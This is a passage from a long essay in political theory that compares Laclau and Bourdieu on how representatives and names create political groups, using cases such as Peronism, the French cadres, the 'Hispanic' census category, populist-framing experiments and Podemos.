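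He also argues that a long chain tends to end in a leader. The less its members have in common, the more they depend on a name, and the most individual name is a person's. Nelson Mandela could symbolize a nation while his movement contained much disagreement. But two of Laclau's own examples count against his claim that uniting around an individual is inherent in the formation of any people. Solidarność was the name of a trade union, and "bread, peace and land" did not name anybody.

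### Why the name makes the unity

Laclau's boldest claim is that the name becomes "the ground of the thing". He starts from a dispute about ordinary names. Bertrand Russell held that a name was short for a description, so that "George W. Bush" might be short for "the US President who invaded Iraq". Saul Kripke objected that Bush would still have been Bush if he had never gone into politics. On Kripke's account, a kind of baptism attaches a name to a person, and the name keeps referring to that person whatever else changes.

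Žižek then asked what stays the same when all the descriptions change. Following the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, he answered that the name retroactively produces the unity of the thing. Laclau adopts this answer, although he admits that Kripke would have rejected both the question and the answer. For Kripke, the man exists before anyone names him.

Kripke is surely right about Bush, who would have been one man without any name. A movement is different, because its name gives it both a membership and a past. Before the summer of the buckets, nothing distinguished the families who would later belong to the movement from everyone else in the city with a complaint. Once people talk about "the bucket movement", they can look back and say that it began three years earlier, with what was then only a petition for a school.

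On this reading, naming creates a category and invites people to feel that they belong to it. It doesn't make them agree on whether to build the school or the clinic first, or give them an office or a treasurer. Laclau partly allows for this, because he says that a name works through practices and institutions as well as words. He imagines a neighbourhood with racial violence where only the trade unions are able to organise against it. Fighting racism is not strictly their job, but after they have done it for a while, people come to feel that trade unionism and anti-racism naturally go together, and "trade union" takes on a meaning specific to that neighbourhood. Here, though, the meaning changed because of what the unions did. If naming includes everything that people do under a name, the claim that naming makes the group is easier to defend but less surprising.

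Laclau still has to explain why a man with a good well would stand in the sun holding a bucket. His answer is emotional investment, and he draws here on the Lacanian theorist Joan Copjec. In her account, people long for a complete union with the mother that they never had. They can't have it, but they can find satisfaction in particular objects, which then matter far more than their ordinary uses would justify. Milk, for example, comes to satisfy more than hunger. Similarly, Laclau says, a community in which nobody lacks anything has never existed, but people feel its absence when a council refuses them water. They attach that feeling to one demand or name.

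Laclau calls the investment "radical" because nothing in the demand itself determined that people would choose it. But once they have chosen it, they cannot replace it at will. If a committee told the marchers to carry saucepans instead, they would probably ignore it. Laclau makes the same point with a remark by George Bernard Shaw, which he found in Freud, that being in love means greatly exaggerating the difference between one woman and another.

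It is plausible that people become attached to names, as football fans do, but the story about infants needs separate evidence. Laclau says that the logic of Lacan's object and the logic of hegemony are identical, not just similar. He supports this by comparing theories, not by citing what members of a movement said or did.

### When the authority grants some of the demands

In the spring the council lays a water pipe. Many of the families who wanted water go home, and the rest have to decide whether "water" can still stand for the demand for a school. If the council then opens a school, the chain of demands may dissolve altogether. Laclau takes his historical example from Gareth Stedman Jones's study of the Chartists, who divided society into producers and idlers and blamed poverty on the idlers' control of the state. This language suited the discontent of the 1830s very well, because the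 government was then taking power away from local bodies.

In the 1840s Parliament passed more humane laws on housing, health and education, and the state interfered less in the economy. Chartists now had to judge each law separately. If they admitted that some were good, they also had to admit that an unreformed parliament could do good, which their theory ruled out. Workers' organisations later re-emerged as trade unions that negotiated with the state over particular demands. Laclau thinks Chartism might have survived by naming a new enemy, the capitalists, as some Chartists had begun to do, but by then the movement could no longer name a common enemy for everyone.

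The case fits the theory, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the concessions. The middle classes had broken with the movement after 1832, before most of the concessions came, and preferred to work within existing institutions. The chain had already lost so many of its members that it might have fallen apart without the concessions.

Joining a chain therefore has drawbacks as well as benefits for each demand. When the Italian Communist Party took up many local causes in the 1940s and 1950s, it gave them clearer aims and better tactics but also subordinated them to its own strategy. Laclau compares demands to Schopenhauer's porcupines, which huddle together for warmth but then prick each other.

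Laclau doubts that any government could satisfy every demand separately and do without enemies. Advocates of the welfare state promised to meet every social need but ended up denouncing private greed. Margaret Thatcher expected the market to bring harmony instead, but she came to denounce people who lived on social security.

### When a rival claims the same demand

So far the frontier has stayed in one place, but suppose a nationalist party opens an office in the shanty town and tells the families that they have no water because newer migrants are using it. "Water" now belongs to two chains with different enemies, and its meaning depends on which chain wins. Laclau calls such a word a floating signifier. A word floats when the position of the frontier is in dispute, whereas emptiness concerns how much a name covers when everyone agrees where the frontier is. In practice, most political words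 are both empty and floating to some degree.

Laclau's main example comes from the historian Michael Kazin's work on the United States. Under Franklin Roosevelt, the left defended the "small man" against big business. From the 1950s, conservatives used much the same language to defend him against officials in Washington and educated liberals. The journalist John T. Flynn, who had always hated the powerful, moved from one side to the other with much the same rhetoric, changing only whom he counted as powerful. George Wallace, the governor of Alabama, used the same language in his presidential campaigns in the 1960s, and Richard Nixon followed with his appeal to the "silent majority".

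McKean (2016), in *Toward an Inclusive Populism?*, argues that Laclau's theory goes wrong in the case of George Wallace. McKean was writing when former students of Laclau were leading Podemos in Spain and Syriza in Greece, and he wanted to know whether the theory could guide a populism that left nobody out. He notes that Laclau repeats Kazin's phrase "not overtly racist" to describe Wallace's supporters, although Wallace had promised "segregation forever". McKean adds that Kazin had used the phrase about two people he knew.

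McKean argues that an empty signifier is not equally open to everyone. Wallace presented himself as a worker, but the "worker" he invoked was white. McKean finds the same thing in the Tea Party, the American conservative movement that opposed Barack Obama. In one survey of members in Massachusetts, a third were students, unemployed or retired. Activists still called themselves workers and contrasted themselves with immigrants, many of whom did very hard work.

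McKean also recalls the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois's story of a white girl at school who refused his visiting card because he was black, which made him realise that he was shut out of the other children's world. Du Bois wrote that he felt his "two-ness", as both an American and a Negro. Other people had already given him a name, so he could not simply take up the name "American worker". McKean argues that Laclau treats such exclusions as accidents of which name wins, when race has settled many of them beforehand.

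A defender of Laclau can reply that he accepts that a chain may shut out demands that clash with those already in it. He also says that a name nobody had to choose can become very hard to change, so he need not believe that black Americans in 1900 could identify however they liked. And because no name fully determines which demands become attached to it, the people it leaves out can sometimes force their way in. In Laclau's neighbourhood example, a trade union takes up the fight against racism, and this changes what the union stands for.

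These answers show that the theory can describe racial exclusion, but they don't explain it very well. The girl refused Du Bois because of who she thought he was, not because of anything he had demanded, and a theory whose smallest unit is the demand has difficulty explaining that. McKean's examples also suggest that what a chain merely leaves aside does shape the identity of those inside it, which Laclau denies. Part of what "worker" meant to Wallace's voters was not being black.

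### The return of Perón

The case Laclau knew best was Argentina. A coup removed Juan Perón from power in September 1955. The new government dissolved his party, took control of the unions and made it a crime to mention his name. It also began talking to Peronist politicians about returning to public life, provided Perón stayed abroad. People began to discuss a "Peronism without Perón".

The countries that took Perón in required him to keep quiet about politics, so he communicated through private letters, cassettes and word of mouth. Forgeries circulated alongside his messages, and nobody in Argentina had the authority to settle what a message meant, so each group could find its own politics in it. Perón encouraged this. He told John William Cook, his first personal representative in Argentina, that he himself had become something like the Pope, and that a man stays infallible by not saying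 or doing anything.

Laclau thinks it is too simple to read this as cynicism. Perón could not have directed dozens of local groups or judged their quarrels from abroad, but he could give them something in common. His return began as one specific demand among others and came to stand for opposition to every government that had kept him out.

The governments tried to break the chain of demands by satisfying some of them. After 1959 unions could operate legally, but they needed official recognition to bargain with employers, which gave their leaders a strong reason to come to terms with the state. Augusto Vandor, who led the metalworkers, wanted to bring Peronism into the political system and leave Perón as a figurehead. In April 1966 Perón and Vandor backed rival Peronist lists in an election in the province of Mendoza, and Perón's won easily. Both lists appealed to Peronists but only one had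 Perón's blessing, so the result is close to a test of what his name could do. But it was a single provincial election, and many voters could remember what Perón had done for them in office.

Later that year the army took power under General Onganía. He dissolved the parties and repressed the unions, and because he refused nearly every group's demands at once, the chain of demands grew longer. A violent uprising broke out in the city of Córdoba in 1969. Left-wing Peronist guerrillas, whom Perón called his "special formations", killed Vandor. They wanted Perón back to lead the country towards socialism, while right-wing union leaders wanted him back to prevent it. Perón used both sides, calling them his left and right hands.

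In 1973 the military government held elections, the Peronists won, and Perón came home and became president. He now had to make decisions, so he could no longer leave his words for others to interpret, and every decision disappointed someone who had expected the opposite. The guerrillas and the union leaders regarded each other as deadly enemies. Only their identification with Perón had kept them in the same camp, though he meant incompatible things to each. He tried to unite them and failed. After he died in 1974 the fighting between the factions got worse, and in 1976 the army took power again and set up a brutal regime.

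Laclau explains the difference between Argentina and Poland by how far each name had been emptied of specific meaning. "Solidarność" remained attached to a programme, which limited what people could read into it. Perón's name was so nearly empty that it could stand for contradictory demands without anyone having to reconcile them. Of the four things a representative might make, the Peronists of 1973 had a category, a strong sense of belonging and enough ability to act together to win an election, but they never had a shared will. Perón seems to have seen the danger. In 1967 he wrote to a left-wing organisation that Laclau belonged to, saying that every revolution passes through three stages, which he called Lenin, Trotsky and Stalin, and that his own now had to reach the last and build institutions.

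Peronism is limited evidence that a name can create a people, because the movement already had unions, voters and a record in government before 1955. During his exile, Perón's name held a people together more than it made one. The case is better evidence that a name can unite people who want opposite things as long as nobody has to act on it. Even then, the emptiness of the name may not explain everything, since by 1973 some of the people who disagreed about what Perón meant had been fighting as guerrillas for years.

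## Where do Bourdieu and Laclau disagree?

Bourdieu and Laclau do not seem to have debated each other. Bourdieu produced his main texts on representation between 1980 and 1984, before either of Laclau's two main books appeared, and he died three years before *On Populist Reason* came out. In that book's chapter on representation, Laclau argues with the British political scientist Ernest Barker, Hanna Pitkin and the French philosopher Claude Lefort. Readers therefore have to infer the disagreement from what each wrote about other people.

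Bourdieu and Laclau share some opponents. Laclau criticises the economist Anthony Downs, who treats the people's will as a sum of interests, and the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who looks for it in a consensus that people reach by reasoning together. Laclau thinks both ask how representatives should respect the people's will without asking how it came about, a complaint Bourdieu could also have made.

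### What exists before anyone speaks

Bourdieu starts from something like a map, which he calls social space. He places people on it by how much capital they have and what kind. Capital, in his sense, is anything that gives its owner power or better chances in some part of life. Money is economic capital, education is cultural capital, and useful connections are social capital. A schoolteacher and the owner of a small garage may have about the same amount of capital overall, but the teacher's is mostly cultural and the garage owner's is mostly economic, so they are at the same height on the map but some way apart. A class on paper is a set of people who are close together on this map.

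Bourdieu argues that people are easier to organise the closer they are in social space, though competition may keep them apart, as when two plumbers want the same customers. He expects a group that unites people from opposite ends of this space, such as a nation, to be less stable, because economic and cultural differences can always split it.

Laclau has no such map. He writes that no demand, taken by itself, has a "manifest destiny" to join with the others. In the shanty town of the previous section, both men could explain how families from the same few streets came to march with buckets. They would differ when the movement tried to add students and nurses. Bourdieu would ask how different the students' lives were from the families' lives. Laclau would ask whether the students could blame the same enemy and whether "water" could stand for their demand too.

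Bourdieu and Laclau contradict each other less than it seems, since both deny that a group's unity is guaranteed in advance. But Bourdieu adds that some alliances are more likely to hold than others, and Laclau makes no comparable claim. For example, the Chartists' middle-class allies left first, as someone using Bourdieu's map could have predicted, while Laclau's theory gives no reason to expect one group to leave before another. This is only a single case, though, and easy to explain in hindsight.

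Laclau could answer that the map has a political history. He describes much of society as "sedimented", meaning that people now take for granted arrangements that somebody once had to fight for. A teacher's diploma is worth something because a state decided to recognise it. Bourdieu would accept most of this. He says that even "left" and "right", the labels voters use to choose between parties, are products of earlier struggles, and that a sociologist who declares that a region or a class exists, or doesn't, changes its chances of existing. But a diploma gets its holder a job whatever its history, and an organiser who wants teachers and garage owners in one movement has to deal with the distance that now separates them.

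The weak point in Bourdieu's position is how he knows what existed before a group was recognised. When he argues that recognised groups cannot be "completely artificial", he infers that they had some prior basis from the fact that they succeeded. That inference may be sound, but he cannot then use the prior basis to explain why some groups succeed.

### Who changes whom

Ernest Barker thought that the followers of fascist dictators reflected their leader's will, when a leader ought to reflect theirs. He called this "inverse representation". Laclau objects that these are not alternatives, because leaders and followers always influence each other, in parliaments as well as in dictatorships.

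Laclau argues that a representative has to take a group's will from the place where it formed to a place where others do not share it. Suppose a member of parliament speaks for a fishing town that wants cheaper diesel. She can't just repeat the request, because most of her colleagues have never been on a trawler. She has to show that cheaper diesel is compatible with the interests of the whole country, so she tells them that the fishing towns feed the nation. When the fishermen hear the speech, they may begin to think of themselves as the men who feed the nation, an idea that was not part of their request.

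Laclau argues that representation can be democratic even when most of the influence runs from the representative to the people she represents, depending on how much of a will they have to begin with. An established professional body may know exactly what it wants and leave its delegate little room. But some people on the margins of a society have never formed a common will. A representative gives them something to identify with, and without her they would not enter public life at all. Laclau therefore calls her task democratic.

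This resolves Barker's either/or, but it doesn't address his worry about fascism. Fascist leaders also won over people who already had votes, parties and unions, and Laclau does not explain how giving those people a new will differs from giving a will to people who had none. Bringing people into public life is also only part of democracy. It also matters whether they can do more there than applaud their leaders.

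Bourdieu also thinks that influence runs both ways, since the group and the spokesperson make each other. But he would ask what the fishermen had to give up, and he thinks the loss begins before any particular spokesperson appears. He calls politics one of the least free markets there are. Taking an active part requires free time and education, and the professionals who have these produce the opinions that everyone else has to choose from. A fisherman who wants cheaper diesel and also a ban on the largest trawlers may find that no party offers both.

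The poorest and least educated people hand over the most power to their representatives, so political power is most concentrated in the parties that fight the concentration of wealth. Bourdieu quotes the Italian Communist leader Antonio Gramsci, who complained of his party members' "stupid confidence" that somebody else was thinking of everything.

Bourdieu and Laclau disagree about what representation does for people who have no voice of their own. Laclau thinks it gives them an identity and a place in politics, while Bourdieu thinks they risk one kind of dispossession to escape another. Both can be right about the same movement. Which effect matters more depends on what those people could have done without a representative, which is often very little.

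### Do reasons come before the leader?

Laclau's second opponent is Pitkin, though he still considers her book the best on the subject. Pitkin discussed leaders who represent people as a flag does, by arousing loyalty. She argued that if loyalty were all that counted, a dictator might represent a country better than an elected member of parliament. She therefore separated the question of what causes people to accept a leader from the question of whether they have good reason to.

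Laclau accepts this distinction but thinks Pitkin fails to ask where the reasons get their force. A reason has to be a reason for somebody. If a follower says that a leader is good "for people like us", there must already be an "us", and if those people have only a weak common identity, the leader may have supplied it. Laclau concludes that people must identify with a leader or a name before anyone can give them reasons for particular decisions.

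Suppose the leader of the bucket movement decides to press for a clinic before a school. A woman with two school-age children would have preferred the school, but she accepts the decision because a quarrel would split the movement. That is a good reason, and she couldn't have had it before the movement existed. Laclau is right that representation can create reasons. Being new doesn't make them worse, just as a father's reasons to save money are no worse because he acquired them when his daughter was born.

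But the same woman had a reason to want clean water before anyone carried a bucket to the town hall. If the leader gives the contract for the water lorry to his cousin and the lorry stops coming, she can hold that against him for a reason that did not come from him. Laclau can hardly deny this, because his own theory begins with demands that people make before they have a leader. Laclau's argument shows that not all good reasons exist before representation, but it does not show that none do.

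Laclau needs those earlier reasons more than he admits. He says that when disorder is severe enough, people want some kind of order and care less about which kind. This may well explain why they accept a strongman, but Pitkin would call it a cause and ask whether they ought to have accepted him. If their only reasons came from the identity the strongman had given them, they would nearly always conclude that they should have.

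### What counts as a wrong?

For Bourdieu, the wrong representatives characteristically commit is usurpation. The word is slightly puzzling, because a usurper takes something that belongs to someone else, and Bourdieu says there is hardly a group to take from before it has a spokesperson. The victims seem to be the individuals, who, he writes, lose control over the group in the same process that makes them one. When M. Bayet spoke for the agrégés in May 1968, he made it harder for each of them to say what an agrégé thought, but he did not seize a power they had been exercising together.

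Usurpation is hard to prove. Bourdieu points out that representatives have a near-monopoly on putting people's interests into words, so nothing clearly shows whether their version matches what people would have said for themselves. The only sign he accepts is that people refuse to take part out of anger rather than lack of interest.

Bourdieu's example is the comedian Coluche, who announced he would stand for president of France and appealed to gays, apprentices, Blacks, Arabs and others whom the parties never represented. Politicians and journalists were appalled. In the polls Bourdieu cites, about two-thirds of respondents approved of Coluche's right to stand. His supporters tended to be young, and he did better in cities than in villages. Workers, office employees and intellectuals liked him most, and business owners liked him least. Bourdieu takes this support as a protest against the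 professionals. He argues that people who simply feel unqualified for politics are more often women, whereas Coluche appealed more to men. This is only indirect evidence of their motive, because the figures he gives show who supported Coluche but not why.

Laclau describes two ways representation can break down, but he does not treat either as theft or say that anyone has been wronged. He says that a name holds a people together only while it actually represents their demands. If the name becomes too independent of those demands, the people ceases to exist as a group. The same happens if the demands become independent of the name, for example when each family makes its own deal with the council.

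Suppose the leader of the bucket movement becomes mayor, bans every other organisation and fills the main square once a year with municipal employees carrying buckets. Laclau can say that the people no longer exist. The families might say that someone has stolen their movement, and Bourdieu's vocabulary suits that complaint better than Laclau's. Bourdieu says that party officials dream of an organisation with no followers, and such an organisation can last for decades. His vocabulary fits less well if the families instead settle one by one with the council, because they may then have lost their movement without anyone taking it.

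Laclau also denies that it is wrong in itself for one person to embody a people. Lefort had argued that in a monarchy the king's body stood for the whole society, whereas in a democracy the place of power is empty and politicians occupy it for a time. He thought totalitarianism grows out of the fantasy of a "People-as-One" with a single head. Laclau grants that this describes some populist movements, but he thinks most are not totalitarian. He sees many degrees between an empty place and a complete embodiment, and suggests that Gaullism gave France a fairly stable symbol that the previous republic had lacked. He adds that in Latin America in the 1970s and 1980s, the defence of human rights was one of the demands that united the people. These are fair answers to Lefort, but they show only that outcomes vary, and they would not help a citizen tell early on which kind of movement she had joined.

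### Can the represented answer back?

A critic of Bourdieu and a critic of Laclau make much the same complaint, that represented people never get to judge what their representative says about them.

Hayat criticizes Bourdieu by distinguishing between representation as imposition and representation as proposition. In both, the representative helps to create the group. In imposition, he gives people an identity and they obey. In proposition, he offers them an identity, which they can accept, alter or reject once they are aware of themselves as a group. Hayat borrows the philosopher Michel Foucault's observation that "subject" can mean a person under someone else's control or a person conscious of who she is. He argues that in Bourdieu's theory representation makes people subjects only in the first sense.

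His main example of proposition comes from Paris in 1848. After the February revolution, the provisional government set up the Luxembourg Commission for workers' delegates to discuss social reform. According to Hayat, the government hoped that this would keep workers off the streets, and it presented them as a class that deliberated peacefully. The delegates refused to sit until the government met their demands, and so won the first social legislation in modern France. They then settled workplace disputes and helped to set up workers' associations. After the commission was dissolved, former delegates were central to attempts to build a united workers' movement, through to the Paris section of the First International in the 1860s.

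The story shows that a government can give a group a voice without controlling what it will say. It is weaker as evidence against Bourdieu, because the people who answered back were delegates, and so spokespersons in his sense, and Hayat does not say what the workers who had chosen them thought of the result. There were also earlier foundations of the sort Bourdieu would have looked for, since the delegates drew on the traditions of the old trades and organised workers had been asking for a common voice since 1830.

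Hayat exaggerates in saying that people are "entirely" subjected in Bourdieu's theory. Bourdieu's best defence is his account of political credit, which describes a politician's power as trust that other people have placed in him and can take away. A scandal can destroy that trust, so politicians work hard to appear sincere and to avoid contradicting their earlier statements. Bourdieu also says that members can leave, protest or found a rival organisation, as opponents of M. Bayet did.

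Part of the criticism still holds. In Bourdieu's account, people can withdraw their trust one at a time, but they need another spokesperson to replace the first one's description of them with a better one. Hayat proposes a test that Bourdieu lacks, which is whether being represented leaves people more able to take part in politics and to dispute what others say in their name. He calls this inclusiveness. Bourdieu mentions a similar ideal, Rosa Luxemburg's hope that socialist leaders would educate the masses until the masses could lead themselves, but he thinks it involved a good deal of wishful thinking.

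Hayat also warns against taking agreement as proof of good representation, because the representation may leave out the people who disagree. He cites the writer bell hooks, who argued that early feminists in the United States had treated the experience of white women as that of all women. The warning also applies to Laclau, since a crowd united behind a name may include people whom the name describes badly.

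Ballacci (2017) argues in *The Creation of the 'People' in Laclau's Theory of Populism* that Laclau treats only the leader or the name as active, while the demands passively take whatever meaning they are given. Because people identify with the leader before they hear his reasons, those reasons may be only excuses for an attachment they already have. Ballacci agrees with Laclau that Pitkin could not distinguish manipulating people's will from helping them form one, but he argues that Laclau can't either.

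Ballacci traces the problem to Laclau's idea of rhetoric as figures of speech, such as synecdoche, in which a part stands for the whole, as "water" did in the shanty town. Aristotle thought more broadly that a speaker persuades through argument and character as well as emotion. On Ballacci's reading, the audience assesses all three while it deliberates with the speaker.

Following Freud, Laclau holds that followers see in a leader something they would like to be, and that their distance from this ideal varies. The shorter the distance, the more the leader becomes a first among equals and the more reasons can count. Ballacci replies that this does not rule out a leader who stands far above his followers. That is true, but Laclau was describing a range of cases, not offering a safeguard against such leaders.

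The demands are also less passive than Ballacci suggests, since families that go home once they have running water weaken the leader. But the objection holds for people who stay in the movement, because Laclau says very little about how they might tell its leader that he has misunderstood them.

Ballacci's remedy is more deliberation. That could help the families in the shanty town control their leader, but it can't easily explain how they came to have a movement. Aristotle's speaker addressed citizens who already had an assembly, while the families may have had no occasion to meet until the buckets brought them together.

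### People who make no demands

The British political theorist Lois McNay uses Bourdieu to criticize radical democrats in her book *The Misguided Search for the Political* (2014). Radical democrats, including Laclau and Mouffe, regard conflict over who belongs to the people, and on what terms, as central to democracy. McNay, whose main targets include Mouffe, borrows Bourdieu's phrase "social weightlessness" to describe theories of political action that pay too little attention to how poverty and humiliation affect the people who are supposed to act.

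Bourdieu explains how this can happen with an idea from the sociologist Erving Goffman, the "sense of one's place". People learn from experience what someone like them can expect, and come to feel that certain things are "not meant for us". Bourdieu thinks this is especially true of those whose lives are hardest. He calls their attitude realism and says it looks conservative only to an outsider who has decided what their interests are.

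A woman in the shanty town may have carried water from the river for twenty years without ever thinking of asking the council for a tap. Laclau's theory starts when somebody asks, so McNay's criticism applies to its starting point too. He can partly reply that he doesn't assume everyone arrives with a demand, because the marginal people he discusses against Barker have no settled will until somebody represents them. But he doesn't explain, as Bourdieu at least begins to, why some of them respond when a movement appeals to them, while others who are just as poor see the photographs of the buckets and think protests are for other people.

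Bourdieu then has to explain how anyone ever rebels, and he answers that a person's situation can always be described in more than one way. The woman may blame her tiredness on her age, bad luck or the council, and he attributes a "formidable" power to anyone who can turn such private unease into something people say in public. This is close to Laclau's account of naming, but Bourdieu would still ask who was speaking to her and whether that person had the standing to make her listen.

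## What evidence is there that groups are made by those who speak for them?

Bourdieu and Laclau illustrate their theories with cases that fit. Studies that could have contradicted the theories would be better evidence. A historian might find, for example, that the members of a group already used a common name and met regularly before anyone claimed to speak for them. Several sociologists have studied the history of a group closely enough to notice this, and political scientists have run experiments in which they write the spokesperson's words themselves.

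### Managers who became cadres

In France a *cadre* is a salaried employee of some rank, such as an engineer, a sales manager or a head of personnel. The sociologist Luc Boltanski, who had worked with Bourdieu, traced the history of this group in *Les Cadres* (1982). He refused to begin with a definition, because people had been arguing about who counted as a cadre.

On Boltanski's account, the cadres began to form as a group in the 1930s. In June 1936, after strikers had occupied factories all over France, the employers and the CGT negotiated a settlement that left the engineers out. Some engineers, who felt trapped between the two sides, founded their own unions and began to recruit other managerial staff under the name of cadres. The Vichy regime, which governed under the German occupation, gave cadres a separate place in its Labour Charter of 1941. A national confederation of cadres followed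 in 1944 and a separate pension scheme in 1947, and in the 1950s INSEE began to count them. By then managers who weren't engineers, such as sales managers, also had practical reasons to want the title.

The cadres thus gained an official category and the capacity to act together in less than twenty years. The engineers among them had diplomas, associations and pride long before 1936, much as the agrégés did before M. Bayet. The new unions linked the engineers with people like the sales manager, who might have left school at sixteen. Boltanski thinks the vagueness of the word "cadre" helped to hold the group together. It gave the sales manager some of the engineers' prestige and added to the engineers' numbers. Laclau makes a similar argument about names, and the cadres, too, could unite without all wanting the same thing.

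Britain also had engineers and sales managers in the 1930s, but they did not combine into one group with its own confederation and pension fund, as the French cadres did. This comparison, of a kind Bourdieu never made, counts against the simplest rival explanation, which is that the jobs alone created the group. It does not show that the spokespersons made the difference, because the French state also acted differently from the British state.

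Aldrin (2014), in *Le problème de la représentation des groupes sociaux*, argues that the French state negotiates only with organisations that have the structure and unity it demands. He cites Boltanski's book to show that outside pressure helps to unify a group, and he names the employers' federation and a young farmers' union among the bodies the state helped to shape. If a minister will meet only one delegation, six separate organisations have a strong reason to merge. The state may therefore be responsible for some of the unity that spokespeople appear to create.

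### How Mexicans, Cubans and Puerto Ricans became Hispanics

In an article that SAGE Sociology (2014) summarises, the American sociologist G. Cristina Mora describes how government officials and ethnic leaders, rather than a single spokesperson, negotiated what the category "Hispanic" would mean and then worked together to popularise it.

Reports on the 1960 census counted Latin American immigrants as white, along with European Americans. Activists objected, according to Mixed Race Studies' description of Mora's book *Making Hispanics*. They wanted to show that their people were a disadvantaged minority, which was hard to do with the census figures.

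Television companies had a commercial motive for combining viewers of Mexican, Cuban and Puerto Rican origin, who differed in dialect and in what they liked to watch. Pacific Standard's *Where Did ‘Hispanics’ Come From?* describes how Spanish-language broadcasters, notably Univision, replaced imported programmes with ones made in the United States. They could then sell advertisers one huge national audience instead of several smaller ones. In an interview with WNYC Studios, Mora explains that the activists and Univision needed the same census data. The activists used it to tell the federal government that a national minority was in crisis, and Univision used it to tell companies such as McDonald's how large the market was.

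A shared language made these people only a plausible class on paper, and people with offices and budgets had to do a good deal of work to get the category onto a census form. Univision's plan depended on viewers who understood Spanish, but they had understood it in 1960 too, when no national organisation or broadcaster treated them as one public.

Mora's history is mainly about the category, not about whether people felt they belonged to it. The Pew Research Center asked about that in a 2012 survey, *When Labels Don't Fit*, more than thirty years after the census began asking every household about Hispanic origin. About half of the Hispanic adults surveyed said they usually described themselves by their family's country of origin, and only about a quarter by "Hispanic" or "Latino". More than two-thirds thought that Hispanics in the United States had many different cultures rather than a common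 one.

### Parties that redraw divisions

Political parties are a harder test, because many political scientists have thought that parties reflect existing social divisions. In the 1960s Seymour Martin Lipset and Stein Rokkan traced the parties of Western Europe to older conflicts, such as those between church and state and between workers and employers. The sociologists Cedric de Leon, Manali Desai and Cihan Tuğal compared the United States, India and Turkey in *Political Articulation* (2009) and argued that parties also create divisions. "Articulation", a term they take partly from Laclau, means joining people with different interests into one bloc and setting it against another.

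In India, caste had often divided Hindus in politics, and it did so again in 1990 when the government announced that it would reserve public jobs for lower castes. The Bharatiya Janata Party, which was then campaigning for a temple on the site of a mosque at Ayodhya, appealed to people of all castes as Hindus. In Turkey, Islamic parties brought together religious businessmen and the urban poor, whom a Marxist would have expected to be on opposite sides. In the United States of the 1850s, the new Republican Party united Northern farmers, workers and manufacturers, many of whom had previously voted for rival parties, against the slaveholding South.

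The timing supports de Leon and his colleagues. Caste and slavery were centuries old, so they cannot by themselves explain why a bloc formed in a particular decade. But other things also changed in those decades. For instance, Americans had to decide whether to allow slavery in new western territories, which would probably have divided them whoever led their parties.

All three countries also had parties that succeeded, so a fairer count would include parties that tried to unite people across caste or class and failed. And because "Hindu" was a familiar category long before the Bharatiya Janata Party existed, the Indian case concerns belonging and the capacity to act, not how the category was made.

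### An experiment in fifteen countries

An experimenter can avoid some of these difficulties by choosing at random who receives which message. Bos, Schemer and colleagues (2020) did this online in early 2017, in Israel and fourteen European countries, for *The effects of populism as a social identity frame on persuasion*. They recruited 8,286 people and kept 7,286 after removing those who rushed, skipped questions or failed other checks.

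All participants read a short news item in which an invented foundation, FutureNow, warned that people's money would soon buy less. One version gave only the facts. The other versions portrayed the country's people as hard-working victims and blamed politicians, immigrants, or both. Participants then rated on seven-point scales how far they agreed that the economy would decline and that policy had to change, and how willing they were to share the article, talk to a friend about it or sign a petition.

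Blaming politicians raised agreement by 0.079 of a point, a tiny effect given that people's answers typically differed by more than a point, and had no overall effect on willingness to act. Blaming immigrants backfired, lowering agreement by 0.118 of a point and willingness to act by about a quarter of a point. Blaming both together added nothing, though Bos and colleagues had expected it to have the strongest effect. Results also varied between countries. Blaming politicians seemed to raise agreement by 0.23 of a point in Spain and lower it by 0.20 in Germany, although the German figure could easily be due to chance.

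Before the experiment, participants had said whether they felt that other people always got more than they did. Among the quarter who felt this most strongly, a message blaming politicians raised willingness to act by 0.11 to 0.19 points. Laclau would expect this, because talk of a wronged people should appeal most to those who think somebody has refused them something. These participants already had their grievance before they received the message.

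Bos and colleagues did not ask whether readers identified more with "the people" afterwards, so their results bear loosely on a shared will but not on belonging. Hameleers, Schmuck and colleagues (2021), in *The Effects of Populist Identity Framing on Populist Attitudes Across Europe*, came closer to measuring belonging, though they used data from the same fieldwork, so their study is not an independent replication. They included a version of the article that praised ordinary people without blaming anybody. It raised agreement with statements such as "Ordinary people all pull together" by 0.07 of a point, but someone can agree with that without counting herself among them. Hameleers and colleagues hold that such messages activate views people already have instead of creating new ones. They took this from earlier theory and could not check it, because they measured these views only after people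 had read the article.

Later experimenters have changed the design rather than repeating it. Kollberg, Lauderdale and Wratil (2025), in *Winning Votes and Changing Minds*, showed about 9,000 people in Britain an argument from an invented candidate on one of nine issues, with or without populist language, and asked for their views before and after. On average, populist language made people rate the candidate lower and changed their minds about the issue no more than plain language did. It was more persuasive than plain language only among people who already leaned towards the candidate.

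Many earlier experiments forced participants to choose a candidate, but the American experiment in *What populism is actually good for* (2026) let them abstain. Policies affected which candidate people chose far more than populist language did, but the language made people somewhat more likely to vote when a candidate shared their views. Populist language seems better at getting people who already agree with a candidate to vote than at winning over those who don't.

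These small effects do not refute Laclau, since the participants in Bos and colleagues' study read a single article, whereas a movement repeats its message for years. Bourdieu would add that FutureNow had no authority to speak for the people, because nobody had heard of it.

A label can have more effect when it comes from someone in charge. In the early 1970s the psychologist Henri Tajfel told schoolboys in Bristol that they belonged to one of two groups, supposedly based on which of two painters they preferred. The boys did not know who else was in their group, but they gave its members more money than the others. Within minutes, the label had produced something like belonging, which lasted at least as long as the experiment.

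### A party built from the theory

In January 2014 a group of political scientists in Madrid helped to found Podemos, deliberately using Laclau's theory. One of them, Íñigo Errejón, had used it in his doctoral thesis on Bolivia. The founders avoided talk of left and right and set the people against *la casta*, "the caste" of politicians and their rich friends. For the European election that May, they put the face of Pablo Iglesias, whom many Spaniards knew from television debates, on the ballot paper. Podemos won 8 per cent of the vote. In the general election of December 2015, Podemos and its regional allies won almost 21 per cent.

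The founders launched Podemos at a very favourable time. About a quarter of Spain's workforce was unemployed, and both main parties were caught up in corruption scandals. In 2011 crowds had filled the squares, shouting that politicians did not represent them, so people with different grievances were already protesting together before Podemos gave them a name. Ciudadanos, a liberal party that used much milder language, also expanded across the country in these years and won about 14 per cent of the vote in December 2015. Some of the votes for Podemos must therefore have come from anger at the old parties, and a new party could have won those votes without Laclau's theory.

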